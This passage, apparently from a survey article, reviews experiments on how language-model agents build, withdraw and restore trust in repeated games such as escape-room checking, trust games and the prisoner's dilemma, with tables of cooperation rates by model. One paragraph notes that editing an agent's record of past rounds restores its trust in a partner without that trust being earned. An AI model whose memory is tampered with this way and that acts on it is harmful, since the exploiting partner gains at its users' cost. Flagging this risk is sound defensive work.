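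The game also affects whether an agent can find out that its partner has improved. An agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma still sees its partner's next move, but a sender in the trust game who sends nothing gets no new evidence, because the receiver has nothing to return.

### Paid checks in an escape room

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how often agents paid to check a partner's work. Four agents try to escape a room by finding a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For the other puzzles, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and each keeps its remaining coins. A wrong one kills the volunteer.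 If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, called D, was a script that gave either right or wrong answers. D made no promises, so the experiment measures trust in a partner's accuracy, not trust that the partner will keep promises. The other agents had to infer D's errors from a conflicting answer to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

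Models differ in how often they check anyone, so Chen compared each with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. This baseline used at least 50 games per model. Chen then gave the agents a running summary of past games and ran five sequences with a D that was always right, and ten sequences of 11 games for each schedule of failures. The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column covers the ten games after a single wrong answer in the first game, during which D was always right:

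| | No memory | Reliable D | Reduction | After one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The first four models learned to check a reliable team far less. One early failure eliminated this reduction in Gemini 3.1 Pro and part of it in Opus and GPT-5.1. Sonnet made no more checks after the failure than it did with a D that had never failed, although Chen also describes it as more suspicious.

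A failure in the first game prevents trust from forming rather than breaking existing trust. To test broken trust, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in games 4 and 5. Checks in the games where D was right rose to an average of 2.51 for Opus and 2.87 for Sonnet. These averages include the three games before the first failure, so the rise after that failure was probably larger.

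#### Which agents the models checked

Chen concludes that after a teammate fails, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focus their checks on that teammate, while the Claude models re-check the whole team. After one early failure by teammate D, 48% of GPT-5.1's checks and 28% of Gemini's were on D's puzzle, compared with 7% and 3% without memory. For both Claude models, the share stayed at about a quarter, which is what checking all four puzzles equally would give.

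Multiplying these shares by the number of checks gives a less tidy picture. The table shows roughly how many checks per game went to D and to the other agents:

| | D, when reliable | D, after one failure | Others, when D was reliable | Others, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
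| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro checked D's blameless teammates about three times as often after the failure, a bigger increase than in either Claude model. Only GPT-5.1 mainly increased its checking of D. The figures for a reliable D come from five runs, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

#### Why the spacing of failures matters

The same number of failures had very different effects depending on when they came. The table gives the share of checks aimed at D by the two Claude models, averaged over the games in which D was right. For comparison, the last column shows how likely D would seem to fail, on average over the same games, to an agent that knew about each failure and simply counted, estimating the chance as (failures + 1)/(games + 2):

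| D was wrong in | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Counting agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.246 | 0.247 | 0.32 |
| Games 1 and 2 | 0.527 | 0.573 | 0.42 |
| Games 4 and 5 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.34 |
| Games 1 and 5 | 0.368 | 0.237 | 0.39 |

Two consecutive failures at the start left agents much more suspicious than two failures spread apart. For Sonnet the shares were 0.573 and 0.237, a far larger gap than we would expect if the agent were only counting failures. Chen suggests that the agent records two failures in a row as a firm verdict in its running summary ("D is unreliable") but does not do this for isolated failures. This response may be rational, since consecutive failures can be a sign of a lasting fault.

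Chen also claims that adjacent failures in the middle of the sequence leave more suspicion than spread-out ones. That is true of Sonnet but not of Opus, although the three games before the first failure pull down both averages. After two early failures, both Claude models directed more than half of their checks at D, so they stop checking everyone equally once there is more than one mistake. Each figure comes from ten runs, and Chen does not claim a statistically reliable targeting effect for either model.

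#### How far trust had returned by the end

Chen reports that a partner with a clean record earned trust within a few games, whereas one that began with a failure earned it back gradually. By the eleventh game, most models' trust in that partner was still below the level for a reliable one. Eleven games are too few to tell whether it would eventually have recovered fully.

In the last three games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D if D's failures had come in games 1 and 2, but 39% if they had come in games 4 and 5. Three good games at the start seem to have made Opus somewhat more trusting of D later on. The other two models aimed a larger share of their checks at D when the failures came later, 92% rather than 82% for GPT-5.1 and 43% rather than 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen takes this to mean that failures do more lasting damage to these two models' trust when they break an established good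 record, but the later failures were also three games more recent, which could explain the difference.

Checking lowered scores substantially in this game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 3.79 coins with a reliable D to 1.92 after two early failures, while GPT-5.1's fell from 3.80 to 2.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reduced its checks for anyone, never averaged more than 1.17. In the games with failures, 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. However, the rules penalize delay heavily, and a cautious model would do better in a game that penalized mistakes more.

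### Giving up on a receiver that returns nothing

The trust game directly measures late withdrawal of trust, because the sender loses every dollar it sends to a receiver that returns nothing. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had five models play the sender for ten rounds, with $10 per round. The amount sent was tripled, and a scripted receiver returned a fixed share of it (none, half or all) every round. The prompt described the agent as a helpful, profit-maximising or risk-seeking assistant and gave the average amounts sent and returned so far.

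Li and colleagues report earnings as a fraction of the most the sender could have earned. The total amounts sent, out of a possible $100, follow from these fractions. Each cell gives the approximate amount sent to a receiver that returned nothing, then to one that returned half:

| | Profit-maximising | Helpful | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $7, $70 | $8, $91 | $43, $97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | $3, $73 | $9, $88 | $24, $97 |
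| GPT-4o-mini | $6, $49 | $10, $55 | $40, $85 |
| o1-mini | $0, $0 | $4, $67 | $87, $94 |
| o3-mini | $0, $0 | $8, $94 | $100, $100 |

Changing a single word in the prompt could stop o3-mini from distinguishing a trustworthy partner from an untrustworthy one. As a helpful assistant, it lost less than one round's money to the receiver that returned nothing and sent almost everything to the one that returned half. As a risk-seeker it sent everything to both, and as a profit-maximiser it sent nothing to either.

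The profit-maximisers also show how distrust can sustain itself. In a later round, o1-mini, which had never sent any money, reasoned that sending it clearly brought no benefit because it had sent nothing and received nothing. DeepSeek-R1 considered, in its written reasoning, sending a small amount first to see what came back. The prompt may have encouraged the mistake, since it told the agent both that it had been randomly matched with a stranger and that the receiver would stay the same, and some models reasoned as if they were playing only once.

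The receiver made no promises and never changed its behaviour. These results therefore show how soon an agent gives up on a partner that was bad from the start, not how it responds when a good one turns bad. The models are also old, from 2024 and early 2025.

### How far trust should fall

Whether an agent withdraws too much or too little trust depends on what the failure reveals about the partner. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 three-decision scenarios that state every probability and cost, so that they could calculate the best choice at each step.

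In one scenario, an agent can delegate each of three jobs to a partner or pay for a guaranteed backup. The first and third jobs are of the same type. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at this type, succeeding 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. If it fails at the first job, the chance that it is good drops to 25%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner, which would make it equally likely to be good or weak. This possibility raises the chance that it is good to 35%. Delegating the last job now costs an average of 5.88, more than the 3.50 for the backup. If the first job had succeeded, delegating the last would have cost an average of 3.18, less than the backup.

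One failure is therefore enough to justify withdrawing trust here. The software change restores a little trust even without new evidence of good work, because the partner may have changed, but not enough to alter the decision. A failure at the second job, which is of a different type, should make no difference.

Chu and Huang tested how seven models responded to 36 pairs of histories that differed in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in both histories of every pair. Claude Sonnet 5 also changed or kept its choice correctly in every pair, but both of its choices were the best ones in only 31 pairs. In one example, it correctly chose more protection after a partner failed a quality check than after the partner passed, but it was too cautious both times. After the failure, the best response was a contract with performance incentives, but Sonnet bought a more protective guarantee. After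 the pass, the ordinary contract was best, but Sonnet bought the incentives.

Five of the seven models made no mistakes on the five pairs where the difference between the histories was irrelevant, and the other two each got one pair wrong. The sample is small, but it shows little sign of suspicion spreading to work unrelated to the failure.

Some models were poor at collecting the evidence that could restore trust. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was to divide the work in a way that showed the agent how well a particular partner performed, even though another arrangement was slightly cheaper at first. Sol took this step all 15 times, Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Sonnet was willing to investigate, since it paid for an unnecessary test in 29 of 32 other cases. Three decisions are too few to observe a slow recovery, but an agent that pays for formal checks and overlooks what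 it could learn by working with its partner may be slow to notice that the partner has improved.

### How the length of visible history changes the response

An agent cannot hold a defection against its partner once it can no longer see any trace of that defection. Even an agent that plays grim trigger, a strategy that normally never forgives a defection, forgives its partner after two rounds without one if it sees only the last two rounds.

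In *The Memory Curse*, pairs or trios of the same model played games of up to 500 rounds and were shown between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when shown two past rounds and in 21% when shown 80. These games involved no promises, so a betrayal here means a defection by a partner that had been cooperating.

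Five of the seven models cooperated almost without exception in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from 1 to 80 rounds. This is weak evidence of forgiveness, because they met almost no defection. The declines in cooperation are also hard to interpret when both players have the same memory, since an agent that sees 80 rounds of defection may be right to defect.

An experiment with unequal memories is more informative. One agent saw two past rounds and its partner saw 80. They played a game that *The Memory Curse* calls a trust game, although both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent:

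| | Both see 2 rounds | Agent that sees 2, in a mixed pair | Agent that sees 80, in a mixed pair | Both see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.2 | 32.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 32.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 34.8 |

Four of the five short-memory agents cooperated less with a long-memory partner than with another short-memory one, so they withdrew some trust. But the short-memory copy of Llama 4 Scout still cooperated in about a third of rounds with its long-memory partner, which saw all of those moves and almost never cooperated in return. The same model can therefore be too forgiving or too unforgiving depending on how much of the past its developer shows it. Some of the gap in cooperation may come from the game's two roles, which have different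 payoffs, because the short-memory agent always had the first.

A short-memory agent can go on cooperating even when outnumbered by agents with longer memories. In a three-player public-goods game, one GPT-OSS-20B agent saw two rounds of history while its two partners saw 80, and its contribution rate was 33 percentage points higher than theirs. The paper calls this resilience, but the short-memory agent earned about 0.33 points less per round than each of its partners, because each player either kept one point or put it in the pool.

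A long history reduces cooperation because of the events it records. When the experimenters kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. This points to a security risk, since anyone who can edit an agent's record of a partner can restore the agent's trust in that partner without earning it.

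### Partners that never contribute

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, most language models adapted to their partners but little to the risk of disaster. In groups of six, each player started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a disaster might destroy whatever the players had kept. Most models contributed about the same amount whether the disaster was unlikely or almost certain. When a model played with five scripted partners that always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the five models.

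An agent's contributions are wasted if its partners contribute nothing, but it needs a few rounds to learn that they won't contribute. After six rounds, there is no doubt that further contributions would be wasted. If the agent has given 2 units each round, the pool holds 12, and even maximum contributions from everyone in the last four rounds would add only 96.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average of 7.7 units before the target was out of reach and GPT-5.6 Luna gave 8.5, or about four rounds at 2 units each. Both then gave almost nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 13.6 units and stopped only when success was impossible. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave even more before that point, then another 12.1 and 11.1 units after it. Qwen's total of almost 30 was well above the roughly 18 it gave in groups of its own copies, so it responded to free-riders by giving more. As *Cooperation Without Adaptation*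 points out, the prompts did not show the pool's running total, so some of this waste may have come from poor arithmetic.

### Withdrawing too late or never returning

Misplaced trust usually loses more points per round than misplaced suspicion, but suspicion can last longer. In the trust game with 10 points, a sender that gives everything to a receiver that returns nothing loses 10 points, while a sender that refuses a receiver that would return half of the tripled sum misses a gain of 5. Suppose a receiver has broken its promise and *n* rounds remain. If it has reformed, trying again lets the sender gain 5 points in each of those rounds. If it has not, the sender loses 10 points and stops for good. Trying again is worthwhile on average when the chance that the receiver has reformed is above 2/(2 + *n*). This threshold is two-thirds in the last round, as in a single game, but it is 50% with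 two rounds left and 9% with 20 left.

An agent that never trusts again after a betrayal makes a serious mistake early in a long relationship but hardly any near the end. Withdrawing trust too late is a mistake at any stage, and the evidence for it is clearest in Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, which kept paying when no belief about their partners could have justified it. Risk-seeking o1-mini and o3-mini did much the same in the trust game. Llama-4-Maverick probably belongs with them, since it kept cooperating with partners it had rated as liars.

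There is less evidence of models that never trust again. GPT-4 defected permanently in a well-known case from an earlier experiment, and GPT-OSS-20B comes close to doing so when it sees a long history. Profit-maximising o1-mini and o3-mini differ because they never trusted their partner to begin with. Of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the slowest to restore trust after a single mistake, though its partner only answered correctly afterwards and offered no apology or new promise. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided both errors almost entirely, but the test covered only three decisions, and the prompt stated every probability.

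## Which models forgive and which defect for good

Tit for tat and grim trigger both defect after a partner's first defection, so that response alone cannot show whether an agent is forgiving. A tester needs to know how the agent behaves after every possible outcome of a round.

### Reading a strategy from four rates

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways: both players cooperated, only the partner defected, only the agent defected, or both defected. If an agent looks back just one round, its cooperation rates after these four outcomes describe its whole strategy apart from its opening move. The familiar rules have these rates, in per cent:

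| | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgiver | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often measure forgiveness by how often an agent cooperates after a round in which only its partner defected, but even the Forgiver strategy scores zero on this measure. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measures how far cooperation drops after a partner exploits the agent, compared with after mutual cooperation. Tit for tat and grim trigger both show the maximum drop of 100 points. The cooperation rate after only the agent defected distinguishes these two strategies better, because it includes the agent's choices after it has retaliated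 and the partner has cooperated again.

Researchers have obtained these cooperation rates in two ways. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) let models play and counted how often they cooperated after each outcome. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) instead described each outcome to a model and asked for its next move.

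Counting how often a model cooperates after its partner defects uses real decisions, but the rates depend on which partners the model played. If a model defects without cause and a tit-for-tat partner retaliates, the model's next cooperative move counts as forgiveness, even though the model defected first. Asking the model what it would do after an invented round avoids this problem and covers outcomes that rarely occur in play, but the invented round has no history behind it.

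### What each mistake costs

Suppose a partner cooperates for four rounds of a ten-round game, then defects in round 5 while the agent cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent has 12 points after round 5. The defection may have been a single slip by a partner that otherwise plays tit for tat, or the partner may defect from then on. The agent's final score depends on its rule:

| Agent's rule | Partner slipped once | Partner defects from then on |
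|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27 | 12 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 27 | 16 |
| Tit for tat | 27 | 17 |
| Forgiver | 27 | 15 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 24 | 15 |
| Grim trigger | 21 | 17 |

After a partner's slip, an agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 points in each of the last five rounds. A grim agent earns 5 in round 6, when its partner is still cooperating, and then 1 in each of the last four. Cooperating therefore earns 6 points more if the partner slipped, but 5 points less if the partner has turned hostile. If *s* is the probability of a slip, forgiving earns more on average when 6*s* is greater than 5(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* is above 5/11, or about 45%.

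That threshold applies to an agent that forgives without limit. An agent that defects only after its partner defects twice in a row scores 1 point less than grim trigger if the partner has turned hostile, so it does better on average when the chance that the first defection was a slip is above 1/7.

Tit for tat does best in this table partly because, after the slip, the two players take turns exploiting each other and the agent happens to have the last turn. In an eleventh round the agent would earn nothing and stay at 27 points, while one that had simply cooperated would reach 30. The alternation also leaves the partner 5 points worse off over the ten rounds.

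### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

The best-known example of an unforgiving model is GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, preprint 2023, journal version 2025). GPT-4 played ten rounds against a script that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After the first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Reordering or renaming the options did not change this, nor did giving the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

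However, refusing to forgive earned GPT-4 more points against this script. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates in round 1 and defects in every later round earns 45 points, while one that returns to cooperation in round 3 earns 29. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that permanent defection can be the best strategy here, especially when the agent knows the number of rounds. When they told GPT-4 exactly what the script would do, it defected in all ten rounds.

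GPT-4 forgave when Akata and colleagues instead added to the prompt that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. It defected in round 2 and began cooperating again in round 3, as tit for tat would. GPT-4 could therefore return to cooperation, but it did so only when it had a reason to treat the defection as an accident. A player who defected on purpose could supply the same reason by claiming to have made a mistake.

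### Random opponents

One scripted defection shows little about how a model treats a partner that defects repeatedly. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random, with a probability fixed for each game and varied from 0 to 1 between settings. They played 100 games at each setting and showed the models the ten most recent rounds.

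Llama 3 cooperated almost every time when its opponent always cooperated, and in fewer than 30% of rounds otherwise. At every level of hostility, its moves resembled grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. Even slight hostility can produce a low cooperation rate under this strategy. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time first defects in round ten on average, and a true grim trigger player would then defect for the remaining 90 rounds.

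Llama 2 also resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents, but it switched abruptly to almost constant cooperation when the opponent's defection rate fell below about 30%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and it sometimes defected even against one that always cooperated.

Fontana and colleagues found no condition in which a model avoided defecting first, retaliated promptly and forgave, the combination that makes tit for tat successful. But forgiving a random opponent is a mistake, because nothing the agent does affects the opponent's next move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time, cooperating earns an average of 2.1 points a round, and defecting 3.8. The experiment therefore shows how much provocation each model tolerates, but not whether forgiving would restore cooperation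 with a partner that responds to the model's moves.

Llama 2's apparent forgiveness could also come from a failure to use the game's history. When Fontana and colleagues showed it the whole history of a game against an opponent that always defected, it stopped cooperating within about ten rounds, then gradually resumed, cooperating fully after round 50. When they showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. They suggest that Llama 2 prefers positive options and has trouble extracting useful information from long prompts.

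### The tournaments of 2025

Payne and Alloui-Cros put models into tournaments with opponents that did respond to their moves. Most of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Every agent played every other, and the more successful types gained copies in the next phase. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. Models saw this probability and up to 20 past moves, and had to explain each choice.

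Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless, OpenAI's models as persistently cooperative and Claude as the most forgiving. Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament, whose other participants were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a random player and an algorithm that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. The table compares that tournament with the one in which the newer OpenAI and Google models met the classic strategies. Both had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and the figures are cooperation rates in per cent:

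| | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, classic strategies | 99 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly other models | 99 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, classic strategies | 99 | 16 | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mostly other models | 100 | 47 | 32 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly other models | 99 | 63 | 65 | 40 |

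GPT-4o-mini was three times as likely to cooperate with a partner that had just exploited it when most of the other players were language models. Claude's 63% comes from the same favourable setting, so it might have been much lower against the classic strategies. The ranking is better supported than the rates themselves, because Gemini was less forgiving than GPT-4o-mini in every tournament that included these versions of both models.

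These rates can be applied to the ten-round example. If the last round alone determined each model's next move, the rates from the tournament with Claude would produce the following average scores:

| | Partner slipped once | Partner defects from then on | Chance that both cooperate in round 10 after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.0 | 14.3 | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 15.5 | 61% |
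| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | 16.3 | 12% |

On these figures, Claude's approach earns more than Gemini's when the chance of a slip is above about 37%. In the tournament itself, Claude grew from four copies to five and Gemini from four to six, while GPT-4o-mini fell to three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

#### Why GPT-4o-mini died out

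The models differed most when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of rounds and grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7% and disappeared. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o-mini's behaviour in this tournament as unconditional cooperation.

The paper's own data contradict its description of GPT-4o-mini as forgiving. After a partner exploited it, the model cooperated 16.7% of the time and retaliated in five cases, which implies that it forgave only one of six defections. Its cooperation rate was high mainly because it opened with cooperation and matches usually ended after one round. It died out because it trusted strangers too much in short games. The tournament had too few second rounds to show whether it was also too forgiving.

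The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* notes that the tested models were relatively small and some were already old. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also released more than a year apart, so comparing them gives weak evidence of a lasting difference between their developers.

### Five models answer directly

Pal and colleagues tested larger and newer models, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the neutral labels L and R for the two moves. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its response to each possible outcome. In a separate experiment they described the last two rounds instead of one. The final column below comes from that experiment and gives the most direct measure of forgiveness: the partner defected while the agent cooperated, the agent then retaliated while the partner cooperated, and the agent must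 choose again. All figures are cooperation rates in per cent:

| | Opening move | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected | After a defection and one retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
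| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five models never cooperated immediately after a partner exploited them, so they would score equally low on the usual measure of forgiveness. Of these four, Claude Sonnet 4 always returned to cooperation one round later, while GPT-4o never did.

When Llama could see two rounds, it cooperated 76% of the time after a partner's first defection but never after two in a row, much like the patient rule in the ten-round example.

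Pal and colleagues used settings that make most models' answers nearly deterministic, so the 50 repetitions do not show how a model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

#### What a constant defector earns from Claude

Claude's answers to the one-round questions match Forgiver exactly, which leaves Claude open to a simple form of exploitation. Against a partner that always defects, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation. The partner earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, which is the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Forgiver averages 0.5.

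The partner gains nothing by defecting in an endless game. If the game can end, the partner gains a little because its 5 points come first. With a 1% chance of ending after each round, the partner averages about 301 points by always defecting and 300 by cooperating. With a 50% chance, it averages 7.33 by always defecting and 6 by cooperating. Pal and colleagues therefore find that Claude's strategy is an equilibrium only when the game never ends.

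Claude was harder to exploit when it could see two rounds of history, because it defected twice after each exploited attempt at cooperation before trying again. This lowers a constant defector's average to 2.33 points a round. A developer could therefore protect this model somewhat by showing it a little more history, without making it unforgiving.

Pal and colleagues also calculated how the strategies would score against one another in 15 variants of the game, and Claude came first in 12. But nearly all the models opened with cooperation and kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, so forgiveness rarely lowered a model's score. Including persistent defectors would have made the test harder.

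### Tests of newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers the newest models in these studies and reports how often they cooperated after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. The figures were 91.7% and 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 72.2% and 1.5% for GPT-4.1. The paper describes these models as close to tit for tat and some Google models as closer to grim trigger. It also reports that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation.

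The paper argues that a 4% to 9% willingness to forgive prevents these models from getting stuck in mutual defection. That seems optimistic for short games. An agent that tries cooperation 4.5% of the time has only about a one-in-five chance of trying it in five rounds. If both players are waiting for the other to cooperate first, most ten-round games will end before either does. Such an agent mainly restores cooperation when its partner cooperates first.

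*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that resumed cooperating after its opponent took the first step. Each player chooses an amount instead of one of two moves, and taking more than the cooperative 3.75 raises its own profit at the other's expense. When the experimenters raised the opponent's amount to 5.625, the agent answered with 5. When they then lowered it to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. Because 2.5 is well below the cooperative level, the result doesn't show whether the opponent's return to 3.75 would have been enough.

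Jung and colleagues had smaller open-weight models (7 to 12 billion parameters) play 30-round games against scripts that either generously sustained cooperation or tried to extract more than their share. Conventional models often failed to retaliate against exploitation, while reasoning models tended to pursue immediate gains even when this damaged later cooperation.

The results from all these studies, in date order, are as follows. Percentages give the rate of cooperation in the next round:

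| Date | Model | Test and opponent | Response to a partner's defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Ten rounds; script that defects once | Defects for good |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 100 rounds; random players | Close to grim trigger |
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 | 100 rounds; random players | Unforgiving with hostile players, lenient with mostly cooperative ones |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tournaments; classic strategies and other models | 0–11% |
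| 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Tournaments; classic strategies and other models | 16–47% |
| 2025 | Claude 3 Haiku | One tournament; mostly other models | 63% |
| January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct questions; described partner | Retaliates once, then cooperates |
| January 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | Direct questions; described partner | Often cooperates at once |
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | Direct questions; described partner | Retaliates, then returns about half the time |
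| January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direct questions; described partner | Retaliates and rarely returns |
| January 2026 | GPT-4o | Direct questions; described partner | Defects for good |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 4–5% |

The players could not exchange messages in any of the tests from 2023 to January 2026, or in those by Jung and colleagues. A model that forgives a partner who defects without having promised anything might respond more harshly to a broken promise, or might resume cooperating more readily if the partner could offer an excuse.

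### Whether the label survives a new prompt

Pal and colleagues repeated their one-round questions with small changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model returned to cooperation after a round in which only it had defected:

| | Original prompt | 1% chance of ending | 50% chance of ending | "Maximize your own number of points" | "Play like a pro" | "Think about fair outcomes" |
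|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 86 | 18 | 32 | 36 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0–6 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Gemini has a range because two of the paper's tables give different values. Every model except GPT-5 changed from rarely or never returning to almost always returning under at least one pair of prompts, and GPT-5's rate still ranged from 18% to 100%.

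Llama switched to grim trigger, which means defecting for good after the other player defects once, as soon as the prompt mentioned that the game might end. It did so even when the chance of ending was only 1% per round, which hardly changes the incentives, so the switch can't be a reasonable response to a shorter expected game. GPT-5's change makes more sense, since it became much less forgiving when the chance rose from 1% to 50%. Claude played the same way regardless of the game's expected length, so it was still classed as forgiving but was easier to exploit in short games.

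Changing the payoffs had less effect on Claude. Pal and colleagues set the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 points and varied how much a player gained by defecting. Claude played Forgiver whenever that gain was below 10, the level at which mutual defection earns as many points as mutual cooperation. As the gain rose from 1 to 9, GPT-5 went back to cooperating less often after it alone had defected, with the rate falling from 64% to 22%. How often Llama cooperated right after a partner exploited it followed no clear pattern. The rates were 86%, 26%, 60%, 34% and 10% as the gain rose from 1 to 5.

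The prompt's wording had the strongest effect. The original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" changed Claude from a Forgiver into a player that always defected, even in the first round. Asking for many points without exploitation made both Claude and GPT-4o cooperate after every outcome. A business that tells its agent to maximise profit may therefore get one that behaves very differently from the agent labelled Forgiver.

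Reminders about the future can push models in opposite directions. Jung and colleagues found that a brief instruction to optimise the total payoff across rounds made several reasoning models more willing to reciprocate. But GPT-4 defected from the start when told that the game might end after any round, however small the chance, according to Pal and colleagues' summary of the journal version of Akata and colleagues' study. GPT-4o kept cooperating under similar instructions, so even two models from the same developer may need separate tests.

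## Whether apologies, compensation and new promises restore cooperation

A partner that has broken a promise can apologise and make a new promise. Both messages are cheap talk, as the first promise was. An agent that accepts them may restore a profitable relationship, or the same partner may exploit it again.

An apology is evidence of future cooperation only if partners that will cooperate are more likely to send it than partners that will not. In the earlier ten-round example, forgiving without limit is justified only if the apology raises the probability that the defection was a slip to more than 5/11. A liar can copy any sentence an honest partner would write, so words alone may not raise that probability.

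### What a payment adds to an apology

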